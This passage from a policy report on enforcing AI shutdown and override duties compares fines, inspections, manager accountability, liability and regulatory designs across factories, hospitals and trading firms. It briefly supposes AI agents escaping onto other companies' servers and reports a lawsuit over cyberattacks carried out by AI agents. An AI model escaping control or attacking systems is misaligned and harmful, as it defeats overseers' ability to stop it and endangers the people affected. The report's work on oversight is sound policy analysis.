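Officials could often avoid a complete shutdown. Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident, then ask who controls it and how to verify that it worked. Suspending one account is enough if a single customer is misusing a model, but not if agents have escaped onto other companies' servers. In both cases officials need to know the source of the problem, and they may not know it in the first hours of an incident.

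### What ignoring an order should cost

A stop order works only if disobeying it costs more than obeying. H.R. 9917 sets a maximum fine of $2 million a day for ordinary breaches, such as lacking a shutdown capability, and $20 million a day for breaches connected with an emergency order. These sums are large for a small AI company but not for a large one. The EU AI Act instead ties its maximum to the firm's size. For most breaches by providers and deployers, it allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

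The table applies both laws to three invented companies, assuming for simplicity that a euro is worth a dollar and that each company earns all its revenue from one AI system.

| Yearly revenue | Revenue per day | Maximum US fine per day for defying an order | Maximum EU fine for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | $20 million | $15 million |
| $5 billion | $14 million | $20 million | $150 million |
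| $50 billion | $137 million | $20 million | $1.5 billion |

The smallest company could not afford to defy an American order for even a week. If customers pay only while the service is running, the largest would lose $137 million in revenue for each day it obeyed and pay a $20 million fine for each day it refused. The daily fine is less than daily revenue for any company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from the system. Under H.R. 9917 the government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few executives would risk defying a judge, but going to court takes time. A fine set as a percentage of daily revenue would avoid the problem.

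Fines based on a percentage of worldwide revenue also have a weakness, since a company can have high revenue and earn little of it from the dangerous product. For violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would instead have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. That would tie the fine to the size of the investment, but cheaper training would reduce it even if the models became more dangerous.

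At the other extreme, Korea's AI law sets a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring the minister's order to stop or correct a breach. SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Neither sum would matter to a leading developer, but a public finding that it had broken the law might.

#### Evidence on fines and inspections

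Research on workplace safety suggests that the size of a fine matters less than whether anyone checks. Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied inspections that California's workplace regulator had assigned at random, which rules out inspectors having chosen firms that were about to improve. They reported in 2012 that injuries fell by 9.4 percent at inspected firms compared with similar uninspected firms. A 2016 review led by Emile Tompa found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect.

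Raising penalties alone seems to achieve less. In the early 1990s the EPA increased its fines for hazardous waste violations almost tenfold. Sarah Stafford found in 2002 that compliance improved, but by less than one might expect from such an increase.

Publicity can make a small fine more effective. In a 2020 study, Matthew Johnson examined press releases that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued about firms with large penalties. Other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres then had 73 percent fewer violations, and Johnson estimated that achieving the same effect would take about 210 additional inspections. This finding supports publishing the names of firms that disable their stop functions.

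These studies cover thousands of ordinary workplaces, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. A regulator with enough experts could inspect all these companies regularly, so the chance of detecting a violation could be much higher than in a factory. The studies are a better guide to enforcement at the many hospitals and offices that use AI systems.

#### Loss of a licence

Stopping a company from operating usually hurts it more than a fine does. California suspended the permits of the driverless taxi company Cruise in October 2023, and the suspension did far more damage than the $1.5 million Cruise paid federal regulators. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide within two days, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. General Motors cited costs and competition, so the suspension was probably only one cause.

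The United States does not license AI models, so regulators there have no licence to suspend or revoke. The EU can ban a high-risk system from the market, which has a similar effect. But a regulator may be reluctant to ban a product that hospitals depend on, and a large provider will know this. Suspending only new sales would put pressure on the provider without cutting off existing users.

California's recommendations include a more modest form of licensing, in which the state would license the auditors who test AI models and could revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. State officials might also assign auditors to companies, so that auditors do not depend on the goodwill of the firms they examine. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

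### Making a named manager answer

Fines on a company may not affect the person who decided to neglect an override, especially if that person has left by the time the company pays. British financial law deals with this through the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and later expanded to most other financial firms. Regulators must approve the people in a firm's most important posts, and each of them has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

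The case of the British bank TSB shows how this works for a computer system. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new platform that a sister company had built. The platform failed, many customers could not use their accounts, and service did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them properly.

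The same rule would suit a hospital that buys an AI agent or a developer that runs one. A named manager would have to make sure the stop function worked, and a supplier's assurance would not be a sufficient defence. This goes further than the annual certificate that brokers' chief executives sign in the United States, because the manager would be accountable for how the work was done and not only for a statement about it.

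Evidence on the British regime is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious incentive to give their regulator a favourable answer. Regulators have punished few senior managers under the regime, which could mean that managers behave better or that such cases are hard to prove.

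Personal accountability can also go wrong. A company may make a manager responsible for the stop function without giving them the budget to repair it, which would move the blame from the nearest operator to someone slightly more senior. The law could require the named manager to have authority over the system, including the right to switch it off without the chief executive's consent. Managers may also spend their time documenting reasonable steps instead of taking them, though a regulator that tests the stop function directly would notice.

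### Liability and insurance

Civil liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, and courts can impose it even if no regulator has inspected anything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework for overseeing advanced AI and argues that liability for severe harms would create consequences for breaching the framework's other duties. It also calls liability the hardest part to define, because the framework states it only as a principle.

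In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks that its agents had carried out, so American courts may soon have to work out some of the details of liability. In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts presume that a product was defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's requirement for a stop function takes effect, the lack of one could therefore make a victim's case much easier.

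Liability only partly protects overrides. It applies after harm occurs, so a firm pays nothing for a bypass that hurts nobody. A small company cannot pay billions in damages, so it has less reason to prevent a disaster that large. Victims may also struggle to show that a working override would have prevented their injury, particularly if the firm kept poor logs.

Liability also does not always change conduct in a useful way. Until 2019, soldiers treated in American military hospitals could not sue for malpractice, while their family members could. Frakes and Gruber compared the two groups and found that doctors provided about 5 percent less inpatient care to patients who could not sue, with no measurable difference in patients' health. An AI company could respond to the threat of lawsuits in a similar way, by adding warnings that nobody reads. A legal standard that specifies a tested stop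 function would give it a better way to reduce its legal risk.

Insurers could turn uncertain future claims into a cost that firms notice every year. An insurer might charge a hospital less if its stop function passes a test every three months, and refuse to pay a claim if staff disabled it without a permit. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and few exist for AI agents, so some have excluded the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard insurance wording in the United States, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from business liability policies. An insurer that adopts them loses its reason to inspect overrides the way German accident insurers inspect machine guards.

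## Applying one rule through many regulators

A company that sells one AI product to several industries may deal with a different regulator in each and face different reporting duties and penalties when the same stop function breaks. Harmonised enforcement would make those duties and penalties comparable. It doesn't require a single regulator or identical technical limits, because some parts of an override rule suit every industry but others would be dangerous if applied everywhere.

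### The same controller at three sites

Suppose a company makes an AI controller that reads incoming data and decides what to do next. A factory uses it to direct a robot arm, a hospital uses it to adjust an infusion pump, and a trading firm uses it to place orders. Four duties could be identical at all three sites:

- The stop must work, and the site must test it at fixed intervals and after every update.
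- A log must record each stop, bypass and restart.
- A named manager must answer for the stop function.
- The site must report any unauthorised, overlong or dangerous bypass.

The values that fill in these duties have to differ. Those in the table are invented.

| | Robot arm | Infusion pump | Trading orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | The arm is still, it holds its load, and the drive power is off | The pump runs at a rate a clinician chose in advance, and an alarm sounds | No new orders go out, open orders are cancelled, and a trader manages the shares already bought |
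| Time to stop | Half a second | One second until the AI can no longer change the dose; two minutes until a nurse arrives | A tenth of a second |
| Who may stop it | Anyone present | Any clinician on the ward | Traders and risk staff |
| Who may restart it | A supervisor who has checked that nobody is near the arm | A clinician who has checked the patient and the dose already given | A risk manager who doesn't report to the trading desk |

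The safe state differs between industries and can vary even within one hospital. Cutting the power protects a worker next to a robot arm, but doing the same to an infusion pump could deprive a patient of a drug. Keeping the pump running at a preset rate may protect that patient, but a faulty trading system left running would keep buying shares. Within a hospital, a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure usually has to continue, whereas an opioid may have to stop.

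Suppose an update to the controller breaks the stop at all three sites, and staff notice before it hurts anyone. In the EU, the factory has no general duty to report the failure. The pump's maker may have to report it if it could have seriously harmed a patient. The trading firm has to report it only if it counts as a major computer incident. The medical device authority might therefore be the only regulator to hear about a defect that also endangers factory workers.

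### Four designs

Governments could apply the four common duties in any of these ways, or combine them.

| Design | Who inspects | Who resolves conflicts | Main gap | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One law with one enforcer | The central body | That body, then the courts | The enforcer knows little about each industry | The law can exclude it, as the EU AI Act does |
| A minimum duty in each sector's law | Existing sector regulators | Ministers or the courts | Activities with no sector regulator | Mostly outside civilian product law |
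| A standard that each regulator accepts | Assessors whom the regulators recognise | Each regulator decides for itself | Firms that no law obliges to follow the standard | Armed forces choose their own standards |
| An international agreement | National authorities, perhaps audited by an international body | Negotiation or an agreed tribunal | Countries that stay out or don't enforce it | Usually excluded |

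### One law with one enforcer

A single enforcer could treat a failed safety override the same way in every industry. No major economy has one for all AI systems, and the closest examples focus on AI developers.

The FRONTIER Act is a US bill introduced in July 2026 and referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says it would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license private verifiers. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

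Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding to renew the final order. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The AI Kill Switch Act has neither safeguard. The two bills would also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict an advanced model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through its own procedure. If Congress passed both as written, a developer could argue that the Secretary of Homeland Security had no power to order it to stop.

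The bill would do little for the three sites. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, so a pump that killed one patient would not qualify. The definition also excludes lawful federal activity, which probably exempts much military use.

The nearest EU equivalent is the Commission's AI Office. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions to the Office's sole authority, including products under EU safety laws and certain systems in financial institutions. The Office would therefore probably supervise none of the three sites, even if the same company had developed both the controller and the model inside it.

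Where the AI Office has sole authority, the European Union's July 2026 amendment limits that authority to the provider and to deployers in the same corporate group. Suppose a company sells an AI agent with a badly designed stop, and an employer then disables the stop. The AI Office would investigate the company, and a national authority would investigate the employer.

#### National enforcement under the GDPR

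The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since 2018, shows what can happen when many authorities enforce the same rules. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with a lead authority in the country of its European headquarters, which for Meta, Google and Apple is Ireland. The Irish authority therefore decides how quickly to pursue complaints against these companies from people in France or Poland.

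The European Data Protection Board, on which all the authorities are represented, can overrule the lead authority when others object to its draft decision. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million over its privacy notices, but after the Board intervened, it fined the company €225 million in 2021. Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States, but the Board required one, and in 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion. Each case took more than two and a half years from the start of the inquiry. In 2025 the EU adopted rules that will generally limit such investigations to 15 months, with extensions for complex cases.

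These cases show that national authorities can reach very different conclusions from the same facts. A board with binding powers can correct them, but it did so too slowly for a case involving a dangerous machine. The EU AI Act avoids part of the problem because any national authority can act against a risky product in its own country without waiting for a lead authority. Other countries then have three months to object, and the Commission has six months to decide whether the measure was justified.

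#### The American dispute over pre-emption

In the United States, a single national rule might override, or pre-empt, state laws. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general statute pre-empting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws.

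In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, denies that the agency has this power. Colorado had already replaced its law in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The threat of pre-emption may have influenced a state law without a decision from a court or Congress, though Colorado had other reasons to rewrite it.

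In Congress, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have narrowed its limits on state law. Their June draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would bar only new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Under that wording, California could probably still require a shutdown function, but not the independent verification of shutdown plans that its advisers recommended in November, which is one of the best ways to check compliance.

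The planned revision would make the federal law a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. It may be hard to tell which laws are more protective. Suppose one state requires the infusion pump's controller to stop within a second of any alarm, and another requires a nurse to confirm the alarm first. The first rule stops the controller sooner, but the second could prevent harmful false stops. Congress would have to name someone to decide such cases, or leave them to years of litigation.

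### A minimum duty in each sector's law

Under this design, legislators add the same minimum duties to machinery law, medical device law, trading rules and so on. Factories, hospitals and trading firms keep their current inspectors.

The EU takes this approach for several industries. Machinery law must incorporate AI requirements, but in aviation the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes new rules. It also must not interfere with the aviation industry's existing authorities and procedures. The Act's requirements also don't apply directly to cars and trains, whose own laws are to incorporate equivalent requirements "in due course". An override duty that depends on separate legislation for each industry can therefore take effect years late in some of them.

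Copying the duty can also lose parts of it. For machinery, the July 2026 amendment left out the deployer's duty to suspend a dangerous system. A common checklist would make such omissions visible, because whoever drafts the machinery rules would have to show where the law requires a working stop, a log, a named manager and reports of bypasses, or explain why one is missing.

The United Kingdom relies on existing regulators without giving them a common duty to enforce. In a 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles for AI, including safety and accountability, and asked regulators to apply them under their existing powers. The Health and Safety Executive would deal with the robot arm, the medicines regulator with the pump and the Financial Conduct Authority with the trading firm. Each could ask for a stop function under its own rules, but their requirements would not have to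 match.

This arrangement also leaves out activities that have no regulator of their own. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, gave recruitment as an example in 2023. If hiring software rejects suitable applicants, equality and data protection law may apply, but no recruitment regulator will test whether an employer can stop the software.

### A standard that each regulator accepts

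Regulators can keep their separate laws and still accept the same test. The Medical Device Single Audit Program does this for device makers' quality management. A recognised auditor visits a manufacturer once, and the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the report. Each still decides whether to allow a product or take action. The FDA accepts the audits in place of its routine inspections but can send its own inspectors when it suspects a problem.

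The AI controller's maker could have the controller's stop channel tested in the same way. Auditors would check once that a command reaches the controller, that the controller cannot block it, and that the log records it. The pump's maker would then test only the parts specific to the pump. Industry has some interest in this. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, suggested drawing on international standards bodies for objective ways to document compliance.

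European law already allows some sharing of standards between laws. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use the relevant standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply with machinery law.

A shared standard still needs a law to enforce it. Without one, a trading firm can ignore the standard, and a factory can buy a certified controller and disable the stop the next day. Regulators may also disagree about what a test result means. If the audit finds that the stop fails once in 500 attempts, the financial regulator might accept the controller and the device regulator might reject it. That disagreement would be reasonable, because the standard is meant to give them the same evidence while letting each decide how much risk to tolerate.

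### An international agreement

Aviation has the best-developed model. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries agree on common safety standards, and each inspects its own airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits their oversight. It cannot ground an airline, but countries can restrict airlines from places where oversight is poor. From May 2021 to September 2023, the FAA barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States because it had found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards.

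The aviation treaty also has gaps. A country can notify the agency that its rules differ from a standard, and the treaty doesn't cover military, customs or police aircraft. A Council of Europe treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, likewise excludes national defence.

Armed forces may have their own override rules. A 2023 US defence directive requires autonomous weapons to have clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off. But the defence department itself writes the rule, uses the weapons and checks compliance. If an army used the three-site controller in a drone, a civilian inspector would normally have no right to test its stop function. Secrecy is a good reason to keep outside inspectors away from some weapons, but it doesn't justify having no independent inspector inside the armed forces.

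#### The British proposal of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

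- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first guardrail, a general version of the duty to provide an override, could help countries that have no such duty. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, plans to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

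So far the government has not specified which systems the agreement would cover, whether those include military systems, how quickly people must be able to step in, or who could order a stop. It has also not named a body to inspect developers, a penalty for breaking the agreement or a way to settle disputes. A country could sign the agreement and require every developer to have a stop button without ever testing one.

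The institute warned Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The agreement could therefore require a level of control that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate. Negotiators could start with what inspectors can already test, such as whether a developer can shut down its own servers within a stated time.

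### Objections to a uniform rule

Critics can object that hazards differ too much between industries for one rule. Any numbers in the rule will be wrong for most industries, but without numbers it may be too vague to enforce. In the three-site example, a factory and a hospital share a duty to test the stop function but use different time limits. This answers only part of the objection, because somebody still has to set every limit. The common duties also need a threshold, so that a café using AI to plan its staff rota doesn't have to appoint a manager for the stop function.

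A second objection is that specialist regulators know more. A medical device inspector knows which drugs must not stop suddenly, while a new AI inspectorate would have to learn this, perhaps from accidents. This is a strong objection to a single enforcer, but a weaker one to a common duty that the specialists themselves enforce. Specialists also have blind spots. A device inspector may never have tested software that behaves differently after an update. A specialist regulator can also become too close to its industry, which is a risk when it relies on manufacturers' employees for approvals, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

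The most serious objection is that a common rule may be weakened until everyone accepts it. The G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant government could weaken the Manchester Compact for every member. The best reply is to make the rule a minimum, so that Canada could require more than the compact does and California more than Congress does. Another safeguard is to follow the EU, which allows an AI Act requirement to be relaxed only when the product's own law provides equivalent protection.

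Technology companies object that a floor does not give them one set of rules. Schruers argues that differing state requirements burden small firms most, and that some may withdraw from a state. His example is laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do so. Legislators should remove such contradictions, which make compliance harder without making anyone safer. But differing time limits on a stop do not conflict, because a controller that meets the strictest limit also meets the others, provided a faster stop is equally safe.

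CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence about the cost of differing stop rules.

Variety can also be useful while nobody knows which rules work. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and said in the December debate that three years of pre-emption would be "a lifetime in AI". But states can learn little from each other's experiments if they all record results differently. If one state tests stops monthly and another yearly, a common definition of a failed stop would let both find out whether the extra tests help.

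A common minimum duty that specialist regulators enforce with their own technical limits is consistent with these arguments, but identical limits or a single inspectorate for every industry is not. Preferably, the regulators would share a test for the parts of a stop that work the same way everywhere. A central enforcer still makes sense for the few companies that develop the most advanced models, because hospitals, banks and factories may all use the same model, and no sector regulator oversees all of them.

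### Staff, joint inspections and shared data

Any design a government chooses will need inspectors. In the early 2020s OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and its state partners had about 1,850 inspectors for more than 8 million workplaces, roughly one for every 4,300. Few of them could also become experts on AI. In 2024 the British government offered its regulators £10 million to build up their AI skills, an amount that a House of Commons committee called "clearly insufficient".

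The EU has the same difficulty. The July amendment's preamble states that the AI Office should have adequate money and enough permanent expert staff, but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process. Outside assessors may be scarce as well. Bodies that already certify products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026 without a separate designation under the AI Act. That period ends about six months before the AI duties for these products begin. Bodies that want to continue past January 2028 will need the designation, and the amendment allows a single application under both laws to make this easier.

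Regulators can save effort by sharing specialists. A central technical team could test the controller's stop channel for the factory, hospital and trading regulators, and each regulator would decide what to do with the results. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose expertise Burnham has offered to other countries, could take on this work. The team would not need the power to order a stop, so that decision would stay with the regulator that understood the consequences.

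Regulators can inspect jointly, as they do at British chemical sites with major hazards. The Health and Safety Executive and the environmental regulators act as one "competent authority" there, because the same explosion can kill workers and poison a river. The EU AI Act similarly lets national authorities and the Commission jointly investigate high-risk systems that present a serious risk in several countries. For the controller, the three regulators could visit its maker together, while each separately inspects the sites it regulates. To avoid the delays seen under the GDPR, they would need a deadline for the joint findings and the right to act alone in the meantime.

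Cooperation also depends on including the right bodies. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and finance. Of the three regulators in the example, only the financial one is a member.

Sharing incident data may be the cheapest improvement. In European aviation, national authorities send occurrence reports to a central repository in a common format, so an analyst can find similar faults in several countries. A record for AI overrides would need to list the product and its version, how the stop failed, the cause if known, and whether someone had bypassed it. The device authority could enter the pump's failure, and the factory inspectorate could search for other users of the same version the same day.

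The law can prevent regulators from using each other's findings. The EU's rules for online platforms and its AI Act may both apply to the same AI system, but under the July amendment, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This limit protects companies that hand over sensitive documents for a particular purpose. At the three sites, a similar limit would let the controller's maker stop the factory inspectorate from acting on the device authority's findings. An exception for failed or disabled stops would prevent this, and the shared record would not need to include the maker's code or any patient's name.
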